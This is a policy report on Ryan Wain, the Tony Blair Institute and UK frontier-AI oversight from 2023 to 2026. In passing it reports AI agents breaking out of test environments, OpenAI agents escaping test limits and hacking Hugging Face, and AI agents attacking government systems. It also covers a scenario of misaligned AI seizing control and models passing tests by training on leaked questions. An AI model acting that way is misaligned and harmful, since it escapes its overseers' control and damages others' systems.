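# Ryan Wain on AI safety and rapid adoption in the UK

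## Ryan Wain, his institute and UK AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Ryan Wain is a British political strategist who leads work on policy and politics at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), which the former prime minister Tony Blair founded to advise governments. TBI wants a public body with technical expertise to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. It also wants public services and businesses to adopt AI quickly, and warns that broad or heavy rules would hold them back. Wain has written far more about adopting AI than about overseeing it, so much of what readers might take for his view of AI safety is TBI's position.

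British governments since 2023 have pursued much the same two aims as Wain, AI safety and rapid adoption. They have found it easier to promote AI than to pass a law on its dangers.

### Wain's career and role

Wain came to policy from advertising. According to *Ryan Wain*, a profile by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, he spent a decade in the private sector. He worked at the global agency TBWA on campaigns for clients including the Labour Party, Airbnb, Lidl and BNP Paribas, then became chief marketing officer of the Unlimited Group. TBI describes him as an expert in political strategy and policy and does not mention a technical background in AI.

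Sources differ on his job title. He was "executive director, politics, insight and engagement" in November 2023, when he gave the interview published as New Statesman's *The Policy Ask with Ryan Wain*. The listing for *Show 384. Ryan Wain*, an episode of Matt Forde's Political Party podcast that seems to date from around the start of 2026, gives "Director of Policy and Politics". New Statesman's *Ryan Wain*, an author page that includes an article of his from June 2026, gives "Executive Director (Politics)". Two undated items, Progressive Governance's *Ryan Wain* and Debatable Discussions' *In conversation with Ryan Wain*, agree with that. The Tony Blair Institute's own profile, *Ryan Wain*, is also undated and gives "Senior Director, Policy & Politics". An undated Institut Montaigne description calls him a strategic adviser to TBI and its executive chairman.

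All of these titles describe a senior political post, and the differences between them probably matter little. Wain does not run the area alone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Patrick Loughran* describes Loughran, its Chief Global Affairs Officer, who rejoined TBI in 2025, as responsible for policy, communications and politics. Wain's title is therefore not evidence that he wrote or approved a given TBI paper on AI.

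Wain's clearest achievement at TBI is the Future of Britain programme, a policy agenda with two large conferences, which TBI says he "conceived, led and delivered". TBI's 2023 paper on AI by Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague appeared under that programme. Wain also had a leading role in TBI's work on the pandemic, which included pressing for as many people as possible to get a first vaccine dose before anyone got a second. TBI credits this work with changing government policy and cites studies as evidence that the policy prevented thousands of deaths. This is TBI's account of its own influence, and the government's vaccine advisers made the formal recommendation. Still, it fairly illustrates Wain's job, which is to get ministers to act on technical ideas.

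### What TBI does, and who speaks for whom

*Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a short description from the Asian Development Bank, presents TBI as a not-for-profit that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, with technology playing a part in all three. Unlike a think tank that only publishes, TBI works directly with governments, some of which may go on to buy or regulate the technology it recommends. It has also taken large sums from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle.

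The only direct evidence of Wain's views is what he says under his own name in articles, speeches and interviews. A TBI paper that lists him as an author or contributor is good but weaker evidence, because co-authors compromise and a contributor may have supplied only part of it. Any other TBI paper shows the institute's position but not Wain's, unless he endorses it elsewhere. Blair's speeches and articles are evidence of Blair's own views. In this report, "Wain argues" introduces only statements he made under his own name or papers that list him, and "TBI argues" covers the rest of the institute's output.

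The rule leaves Wain with a thinner record on AI safety than his job would suggest. He may well agree with everything his colleagues publish, but because he is an employee, his silence is poor evidence that he does.

### Frontier models, sector rules and adoption

Only a few companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that the UK has no such developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) Any British rule on frontier models would therefore apply mostly to foreign firms.

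Adoption means the use of AI by public services, businesses and citizens, as distinct from the development of new models. For example, a hospital adopts AI when it uses an American model to write up consultations. Britain could do very well at adoption without building a frontier model.

Under sector-specific regulation, existing regulators oversee AI according to how people use it. For example, the medicines regulator covers diagnostic tools, and the financial regulator covers software that scores loan applications. The government does not have to define "AI" in law, and each regulator already knows its field. But this approach leaves a gap, because the general-purpose model underneath belongs to no sector until someone applies it to a particular task. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese (2026) that laws on medical devices,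 financial services and civil emergencies may apply to AI in places, but that there is "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

### The AI Security Institute and its powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government's response to the part of that gap that concerns knowledge. Its scientists test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. They also study whether developers' safeguards hold, and report to ministers. It grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023, and Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November.

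AISI has no statutory powers. It cannot fine companies or compel them to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. It tests only what developers agree to let it test. This arrangement has worked better than a sceptic might expect. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government. But developers can withdraw their agreement. Even the most recent announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is a request. The prime minister "has asked" companies to be transparent and "is offering" them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

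### From the white paper to the missing bill, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five general principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress) within their own fields. This approach was almost entirely sector-specific and did little to address frontier models.

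On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, though they had no legal obligation to do so. When the New Statesman asked Wain later that month which policy the UK was getting right, he chose the summit, for "finally recognising that technology has changed everything". He was praising it for taking technology seriously, and it would be a stretch to infer a view on catastrophic risk from that.

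Labour promised to go further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which committed it to binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative programme, repeated the aim in cautious terms, but ministers listed no AI bill and then repeatedly postponed one.

Policy on adoption moved much faster. On 13 January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and backed all 50 of its recommendations. These included special zones for data centres, a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, and trying out AI in public services and spreading whatever worked.

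A month later the government also changed its language on safety. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Ministers complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. On 14 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's stated purpose but did not alter its legal position.

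### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. His priorities were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care, but *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he also quickly changed technology policy. He abandoned the national digital ID scheme, an idea TBI had campaigned for. He also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created three years earlier, and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend Cabinet without making him a full member.

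Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector all moved to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI Taskforce would drive the overall strategy. Other pieces went elsewhere. Ball reported that the business department would handle wider adoption and emerging technologies, while the culture department took over the government's AI incubator. The official case for this was that technology underlies every industry and should not sit in a silo. Ball's worry was that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it, and one consultant expected to get no work done before September or October. (At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of the abolished department.)

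Pressure for a law grew over the autumn. Breese traces it partly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and partly to reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), ministers were looking in early September at powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. More than 70 MPs and peers went much further, asking Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities and might escape human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

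At the Labour conference later that month, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and to seek a global code. Narayan sounded less keen on domestic legislation. He told an audience there that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

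This was a weak argument. Buyers told Breese that the minister was overstating English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is far short of a prohibition. The nearest case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, did not settle whether such training infringes copyright, because Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. A shortage of data centres is also a weak safeguard, because the government is trying to end it. Official estimates have capacity rising from 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 to between 3.3 and 6.3 by 2030. Neither point applies to a model that a company trains in California and sells in Britain.

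By 12 October Narayan had changed his tone. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and the Cabinet Office said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to deal with AI incidents, near misses and loss of control. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation with industry to follow. Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks it is far broader. She argues that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could then inspect it, require tests and impose sanctions. Much will depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write. On either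 reading the amendment is a cyber-security measure, whereas Labour promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models themselves.

On 30 November, Burnham read from a letter by AISI's directors to the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. AISI published the letter that day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) has the key passages. The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous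 six months combined.

He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

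The only bill in the announcement was the cyber bill. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, published on 2 December, Barker (2026) expected the coming year to be hugely important for AI regulation and said Burnham wanted Britain "in the driving seat".

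## What Wain himself has said about AI, the state and risk

In his main statements from July 2023 to June 2026, Wain never mentions Labour's AI bill or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. He writes about AI mostly as a way to rebuild public services. He discusses how Britain can get access to frontier models but not whether they are safe. The closest he comes to a rule about risk is one sentence about privacy in policing.

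### Growth, planning and the AI summit, 2023

On 18 July 2023 Wain gave a ten-minute talk, "Getting Britain Ready for Growth", at TBI's second Future of Britain conference. According to the summary in the Tony Blair Institute's *Future of Britain Conference 2023* (2023), he argued that a determined government could create the conditions for growth within three years. The summary does not mention AI. At the same conference, TBI's chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, interviewed Ian Hogarth, chair of the taskforce that became AISI, about AI and how countries might regulate it together.

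The interview in which Wain praised the Bletchley summit came four months later. The New Statesman first published it on 24 November 2023, in a special print edition on Labour policy. He could easily have raised AI regulation in answer to two of the questions, but he chose planning reform as the coming law he most looked forward to, and Canada's merger of small pension pots into large funds as the foreign policy he wanted Britain to copy. The answers were very short and Labour had not yet promised an AI bill, so they are weak evidence of anything beyond his priorities at the time.

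### Digital ID, autumn 2025

By 2025 Wain's main subject was digital ID. In *Time for Digital ID*, Puddick and Wain (2025) proposed that the government give every resident over 18 a verified login. People could use it to prove who they are, or to prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing their date of birth. The government could also offer services before anyone applied, for example by combining the NHS record of a birth with tax data on earnings to offer the parents child benefit.

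Each department would keep its own records and the ID would link them, so no single database would hold everything. Citizens could see what the government knew about them and why, and audit trails would help catch officials who exceeded their authority.

Wain promoted digital ID widely that September. In *Here comes the 'Brit Card'*, Wain wrote in The Independent that Britain needed it to control its borders, cut benefit fraud and fix public services. Wain called it "a very sane first step" in one article for the radio station LBC, and argued in another that such reforms could restore faith in politics by showing that government can deliver.

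In *Digital ID is a step towards "checkpoint Britain"* (2025), Rebecca Vincent, interim director of the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, accused TBI of planning from the start for the ID to creep into everyday life. TBI's paper openly proposes making the ID the front door to government for everything from potholes to school reports. Wain and Vincent agree about how far the scheme would reach but disagree about whether that is dangerous.

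On the Debatable Discussions podcast, Wain said there were "legitimate concerns" about digital ID and that the design of the system should address them. The episode dates from autumn 2025, based on a question about Donald Trump's new Gaza plan. He also described a radio debate with the left-wing writer Owen Jones, who had argued that digital ID would give a powerful tool to a future Trump-like government. Wain answered that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had not needed digital ID, and that Jones had ended up on the same side as Nigel Farage, the Reform UK leader.

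Neither answer addresses the point. Separate databases and audit trails restrain a government that follows its own rules, but a later government with a majority could change the rules and keep the system. Wain is right that a police state does not need digital ID, but it might still find digital ID useful.

On the podcast, Wain also called TBI's think-tank side "the bit that I run", which suggests he has more say over its papers than his job titles convey.

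The political case for digital ID soon weakened. Puddick and Wain had relied on a poll showing 62 per cent in favour and 19 per cent against. Six months later, 43 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *More of UK public support digital ID than oppose, new research finds* (2026). The comparison is rough, because people in the first poll answered after hearing how the scheme would use data and what it was for. Even so, support looks weaker than the paper suggested. The government had already dropped its plan to make the ID mandatory for anyone wanting to work, as Roberts describes in *The problem with digital-IDs* (2026). Wain responded, in a Tony Blair Institute (2026) press release that week, that "people will choose it" if digital ID made dealing with the state easier.

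### The December 2025 playbook

Wain's fullest statement on AI is the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the State* (2025), a letter advising political leaders that he alone signed on 18 December. It sets five priorities for 2026: a plan for AI sovereignty, new institutions and better use of data, public-service reform, cheap electricity, and safety, by which he means defence, crime and borders. In the safety section, he urges leaders to build a defence industry that can make drones and AI weaponry, but does not mention limits on their use.

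Wain warns against confusing sovereignty with self-sufficiency. The United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so he argues that a country trying to build its own frontier model in isolation would be pursuing a "vanity project" that left it "poorer and weaker". His alternative is to "control, steer, depend". A country should control what is critical, such as national-security data and digital identity. It should steer the market where it has leverage, for example by using public procurement to shape standards. It should depend on foreign partners for the rest, as Britain does when it rents computing power from American cloud companies. He thinks Britain's opportunity lies in applying AI to health, the life sciences and clean technology.

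This is sensible industrial policy, but the formula does not obviously cover the safety of the models themselves. A government that depends on an American model does not control it, and the only means of influence Wain mentions is procurement. That could be a strong one. The NHS, for instance, could refuse to buy any model that AISI had not tested. Wain does not suggest this, and it would do nothing about a dangerous model that the state never buys.

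He mentions AISI once, as a new institution "now gaining global traction". He pairs it with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs speculative research, and describes both as "designed for speed and high-risk scientific discovery". That description fits ARIA much better than AISI, which tests other people's models. Wain admires the British state for managing to create something new and fast, but he does not discuss what AISI has found or whether it should have the legal powers it lacks.

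### A theory of reform for public services

In *There's one thing that could improve all public services*, a January 2026 article for The Independent, Wain explained why he thinks AI matters so much to government. He argued that Tony Blair's governments had a theory that applied across public services, which was that giving people a choice of school or hospital would create competition and raise quality. No government since, in his view, has had such a theory. He proposes a new one, in which the state uses data to make services personalised, preventative and available at any hour.

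Wain gives the example of someone developing a mental illness. They might see a GP, drop out of work and end up on benefits, and each department could hit its own targets while the person got steadily worse. Digital ID would let services share the person's information, with their consent, so that somebody could step in early.

In *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, Large and Wain (2026) set out the economics behind this. Services such as nursing and teaching depend on people's time, so their productivity is hard to raise, but their wages have to keep up with those in industries where productivity is rising. Costs therefore rise faster than results, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Large and Wain report that inputs to UK public services rose by almost 25 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while output rose by only 14 per cent. They think AI can break this pattern by taking over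 routine work and spotting problems while they are still cheap to fix.

Their design starts with digital ID. Shared platforms, such as a much-expanded NHS App, would sit on top of it. Schools, hospitals and job centres could plug AI tools from competing suppliers into these platforms, which would feed a "system-intelligence layer". This software would turn millions of everyday events, such as missed appointments or delayed referrals, into early warnings for staff and ministers.

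The best working example in the paper is school attendance in England, which fairly illustrates what Wain means by prevention. More than 20,000 schools send their registers to the Department for Education every day, and it returns an analysis that flags pupils who are close to missing a tenth of their schooling. Oldham Council linked this data to secondary-school admissions to find children who might struggle with the move. Its staff made more than 350 home visits before term began to sort out transport and uniforms, and attendance in the group rose by four percentage points. The paper gives no comparison group, and the visits may have mattered more than the data.

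Large and Wain do take safeguards seriously. Identifiable data would stay on the platform that collected them, every warning would come with its source and a confidence level, and trained staff would make the decisions. Citizens could withdraw consent to the use of their data. But under the paper's plans for the courts, AI would recommend sentences and assess the risk that offenders pose. This is hard to reconcile with consent, because a defendant is in no position to opt out.

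The paper is vaguer about what happens when a system does harm. Results below a set threshold would trigger "support or review". Inspectorates such as Ofsted, which covers schools, would become "assurance partners" that check data and give early warnings. Government would certify tools from outside companies, so presumably it could withdraw a certificate. The paper does not give any independent body the power to switch off a harmful system against the wishes of the department running it.

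### NHS data in exchange for frontier models

Wain wrote about frontier models again in June 2026, after Andy Burnham won the parliamentary seat of Makerfield and a month before Burnham became prime minister. In *Makerfield is Labour's last lifeline* (New Statesman, 2026), Wain argued that Britain should take its best data, above all the NHS's, and "trade access to it for access to the frontier models". Otherwise, he argued, the country would rely on technology from elsewhere and then act surprised "when it is taken away".

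This at least addresses the weakness in "control, steer, depend", which is that a supplier can cut off a country that depends on it, but it is less clear whether the trade would help. If a company later withdrew its model, Britain could hardly take back what the company had learned from patients' records. A government bargaining for access would also have a reason to be less strict with the same companies about safety. In January Wain had promised citizens control over their own data, but he does not explain whether patients could refuse to be part of the deal, though he gives the idea only a few lines.

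Wain rejects leaving AI to run its course. He writes that it would be reckless to sit back and let "an uncontrolled explosion go off", and he wants a "controlled explosion" instead. He draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and the danger he has in mind is economic and social upheaval. He proposes to control it through cheaper energy, welfare reform, training, faster planning and a stronger centre of government.

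Wain's silence on the AI bill means more here than it did in 2023, because the article lists what Burnham should do in office. If Wain had thought a law on frontier models urgent, this was the place to ask for it. But the list is short and also leaves out digital ID, his main cause the previous autumn.

### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition most clearly shows how Wain treats a technology that does both good and harm. Cameras scan the faces of everyone who passes in a public place, and software compares them with a police watchlist. When the Home Office announced more camera vans in August 2025, Wain called the decision a "no-brainer" in UKTN's *UK facial recognition rollout is a 'no-brainer', claims Tony Blair Institute* (2025). He said the police would pixelate the face of anyone not on the list and store no data, "end of". He saw the real risk to democracy as failing to deal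 with voters' grievances about violent crime.

His December playbook turned this into a general rule. Privacy debates are vital, he wrote, "but they should shape implementation, not block it".

The results give his case some support. By May 2026 facial recognition had helped the Metropolitan Police arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, some of them suspected of violent and sexual crimes, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Most people also seem to approve. Home Office research from 2025, cited by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, found that 64 per cent supported police use of facial recognition. The arrest total leaves out how many faces the cameras scanned and how many people officers stopped by mistake.

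Under Wain's rule, the police should have the technology, and critics may argue only about the terms, such as who goes on the watchlist or how long the police keep an image. Critics may not conclude that some uses are unacceptable on any terms. The rule does not specify who sets the terms, how many errors are too many, or who can order a police force to stop using the technology.

His assurance about deleting data does not fill the gap, because it protects only people whom the software correctly ignores. It would not have helped the man who, UKTN reported, brought a legal challenge against the Metropolitan Police in the same month after the system wrongly identified him as a suspect.

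Critics also worry about where the technology leads. Wain's playbook cites the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, telling a TBI reception that technology could transform criminal justice. The Spectator reported that, apparently at the same event, she told Blair her vision as justice secretary had been a version of Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, in which "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was talking about part of the justice system, not the public at large, and Wain did not repeat the phrase, but her endorsement is still awkward for someone trying to reassure people about privacy.

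The campaign group Liberty makes the most practical objection. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, accepts that Parliament cannot pass a new law for every tool. She wants one general law that can adapt, and a regulator strong enough to enforce it. Her evidence includes a database that held information on more than 90 per cent of Bristol's population, including mental health records and free school meals. The council and Avon and Somerset Police used it to build models that scored adults and children for risk. A police ethics committee warned in 2016 that the public must be told, but it was not. The force said it had an ethics group to review its AI systems, but a records request in 2023 showed that the group had never met. Two of the models ran for years before their operators quietly shut them down as inaccurate.

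That case is a problem for Wain's rule. The privacy debate took place and the advice was good, but it had no effect because nobody had to act on it. Critics who cannot block a system may therefore be unable to shape it.

*Policing That Makes Britain Safer* (2026), from the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), calls for national standards on privacy and fundamental rights. It also points out that the police inspectorate cannot force police to act on its recommendations, and asks for "real regulatory powers" to change that. The commentary names no author, but TBI's *The Reimagined State* lists it as the full paper behind an article on policing that Wain wrote for the Telegraph in February 2026. The commentary is firmer about inspectorates than Large and Wain had been a week earlier. But the new powers would cover police performance in general, with no specific right to suspend a technology. TBI also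 wants facial recognition across the UK "urgently", and would not make the rollout wait for the new powers.

In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's current use of the technology was lawful and proportionate (UnHerd, 2026). The ruling covers only that force's practice and does not create a regulator for the others. The government finished consulting on a new legal framework in February, but the Home Office had already said it wanted all forces to use the technology "with greater confidence and more often" (New Statesman, 2026). The government has also set up a body called Police.AI to scrutinise police systems. Cardoso welcomes this but says the body needs the power to regulate.

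Wain and Liberty could probably agree on much of what a law should contain, but they disagree about whether it has to come first. In June 2026, with no such law in place, London's police announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho.

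## The case for an expert institute and oversight of the most capable models

Wain has praised AISI without saying what powers it should have. TBI comes closer to specifying them in two papers, from June 2023 and September 2024. Neither lists him as an author or contributor, although the first came out under the programme he led. In both, TBI makes a good case that the government needs its own experts on frontier models, but is much vaguer about what should happen when those experts find something dangerous.

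### The 2023 plan for a national laboratory

Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, listed six kinds of risk from AI: technical, ethical, social, economic, security and existential. Their examples range from biased hiring software to the design of nerve agents. They wrote that, in the extreme case, AI systems smarter than people and poorly aligned with human aims could try to seize "ultimate control". They did not estimate how likely this was, but they took it seriously enough to plan for it, which Wain has not done in his main statements on AI.

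They thought the leading AI companies had mostly behaved responsibly, but they did not want to rely on that. Competition makes safety a lower priority for companies, and a company that controlled very advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. The government also did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Its advisers had missed the importance of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, until ChatGPT was headline news.

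Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. It would develop ways to examine and contain advanced AI systems, keep Britain and its allies close to the frontier of knowledge, and fund research into kinds of AI that are easier to understand and control. It would not make AI more capable without also making it safer. They also suggested that Sentinel could assess whether superintelligence was likely within two years and help coordinate a slowdown.

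They wanted the same body to do research and shape regulation because so little is known about these models. Researchers keep discovering new abilities in models that people are already using, so nobody can list in advance everything a regulator should test for. If test questions become public, a developer may also train its next model on them, and that model may then pass without being any safer. Sentinel would have to keep inventing tests, keep some of them secret, and advise on rules as it learned. A separate AI regulator would follow in the "medium term".

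Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to have an expert leader, tight security and freedom from the usual civil-service rules. They cited Google DeepMind's earlier budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference point for its funding, and thought it better not to fund the laboratory at all than to make it too small to matter globally. AISI does much of the testing they had in mind, but on a smaller scale. By 2024 the government had allocated it £400 million until the end of the decade. Blair and Hague cannot take full credit for AISI, because Sunak's government had launched the taskforce that became AISI two months before their paper appeared.

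### The 2024 plan for a limited bill

By September 2024 Labour was drafting its AI bill, and the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) brought together people from industry, universities and civil society to advise on it. The result was *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). Its authors were Jakob Mökander and Marie Teo of TBI, Helen Margetts, Robert Trager and Keegan McBride of Oxford, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge researcher who had advised the technology secretary. Contributors included staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which the bill might have covered. According to an editor's note, the authors and contributors do not necessarily agree with every point, so the paper is weaker evidence of TBI's view than one written only by TBI staff.

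Mökander and colleagues wanted to keep sector-specific regulation and pay for it properly. The government had set aside £10 million to build existing regulators' abilities in AI, one-fortieth of what it had allocated to AISI. Some fields, such as educational technology, had no regulator. They asked for more money, expertise and powers for regulators, and a timetable for filling the gaps. They argued that the government could justify a separate bill on frontier models only alongside these measures.

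The bill would be narrow. It would impose duties on the best-resourced developers and make AISI a legally independent body, free to advise the government and the public, but not a regulator. The 2024 plan compared AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, a technical body with no regulatory role, and warned that companies would cooperate less freely if the people examining their models could also punish them. This was a change from 2023, when Blair and Hague had wanted to tie research closely to regulation. AISI would instead have to persuade others to act on its findings.

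The authors also thought that frontier models posed only limited security risks at the time, so heavy restrictions were not yet justified. That view was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks. They cited AI agents that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Blair and Hague had warned in 2023 that highly capable agents might prove too dangerous to develop.

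### Following one model through the proposed system

Suppose an American company is about to release a model that could help amateurs break into hospital computers. The two papers partly describe what would happen next.

The 2024 bill would probably cover the model, because it would apply to well-resourced developers of highly capable systems and exempt smaller ones. But the authors did not set the dividing line. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation. The American executive order then in force set one ten times higher, and a Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. These are all rough proxies for danger, because training gets cheaper and a small model can specialise in something harmful. The authors suggested combining several measures and updating them, and left the choice of measures and levels to later consultation.

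AISI could test the model but would not have to. The authors made the developer responsible for testing and thought a market of private evaluators might do much of it, using standards that AISI had helped to write. Britain would not need to retest a model for public safety if another signatory of the Bletchley declaration and its successor from the 2024 Seoul summit had already done so. The authors did not specify who would approve the private evaluators, or what would stop a company from picking a lenient one.

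Whether testing would be compulsory is less clear. Blair and Hague thought companies could pledge to share their code and other details with Sentinel, and that this could become a legal requirement if enough countries agreed. Mökander and colleagues started from promises that 16 companies had made at Seoul, including promises to assess risks and decide in advance which would be intolerable. They called making such promises binding a step in the right direction, but elsewhere left open what binding requirements, "if any", developers should face. They did not propose a clear legal right for AISI to see a model. They left the details of access for later and warned that asking for too much would encourage other governments to do the same.

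If the test confirmed that the model was dangerous, AISI would report publicly on whether the company had met its obligations, and ministers could penalise it if it had not. But a company that tested its model properly and reported an alarming result might have done everything the law required. Under the Seoul promises, the company should have a process for a model that exceeds its limits, but it sets those limits and writes the process itself. Neither paper defines a result that would automatically prevent release.

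Neither paper clearly proposes giving anyone the power to stop a model's release. The 2024 paper accepted that the government would need some way to intervene if the risk was high enough. Its options included delaying a release, imposing fines and withdrawing government contracts, but it doubted that Britain could block a release worldwide on its own. It suggested that ministers might hold the power to impose penalties at first, and that a new regulator might eventually follow.

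Blair and Hague made the more practical suggestion that companies put their most capable models through Sentinel's evaluations before supplying them to participating governments. Wain's "control, steer, depend" lacks this use of procurement for safety. The evaluations would protect a hospital that was considering buying a model, but they would not protect a hospital from criminals who used the model to attack it.

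### What AISI can find and what it cannot compel

AISI's record supports the argument for public expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that only the UK and the US had access to frontier models before release (IT Pro, *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*). Britain has gained this access without passing a law, which is the best evidence for the collaborative approach.

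But AISI cannot make a company act on what it finds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any response when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of a legal right of access, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. The 2024 paper's proposed bill would have covered incident reporting, but the paper left access and the power to halt a release unresolved.

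Testing before release may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during testing, so a check just before release would not have prevented it. The Seoul promises cover risks throughout a model's life, and a binding version could in principle cover a company's internal tests. The committee treats weak controls inside companies as a separate gap.

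The attack led Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to write to Narayan. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and objected to Matt Clifford remaining chair of ARIA while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. ARIA does not test models for the government, but Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to have ARIA's freedoms and suggested that someone from a leading AI company could run it. They also wanted company experts to spend a year in government, under a code of conduct that was "not onerous". An expert institute has to recruit from the few companies it examines, so it probably needs stricter rules on conflicts of interest than Blair and Hague had in mind.

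### Whether AISI's remit is too narrow

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, thinks AISI tests the wrong thing. Its paper *Safety first?* (2024) argues that a general-purpose model is not safe or unsafe in itself, because its safety depends largely on the product built from it and the people who use it. A model might do well in AISI's tests and still give bad advice in a benefits office. Small changes after testing can also override a model's safety features, so AISI may approve one version while the public uses another.

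They want AISI to work with sector regulators to test products in the settings where people use them. TBI's position is similar. Mökander and colleagues agreed that many risks depend on how and where people use a model, and wanted AISI to share what it learns with regulators. Such testing is more pressing because TBI's plans for public services would put AI into schools, hospitals and job centres, where most failures would have nothing to do with weapons or cyber-attacks.

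The main disagreement is over how much power regulators should have. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AISI and other regulators to be able to demand models and training data, and to block releases. It compares AI with medicines, where companies help to develop the standards but the regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. The comparison is a good answer to TBI's fear that enforcement would ruin cooperation, because drug companies still work with regulators who can reject their products. The Ada Lovelace Institute also reported in May 2024 that three of the four main developers had failed to give AISI the early access it asked for. Access has since improved but is still voluntary.

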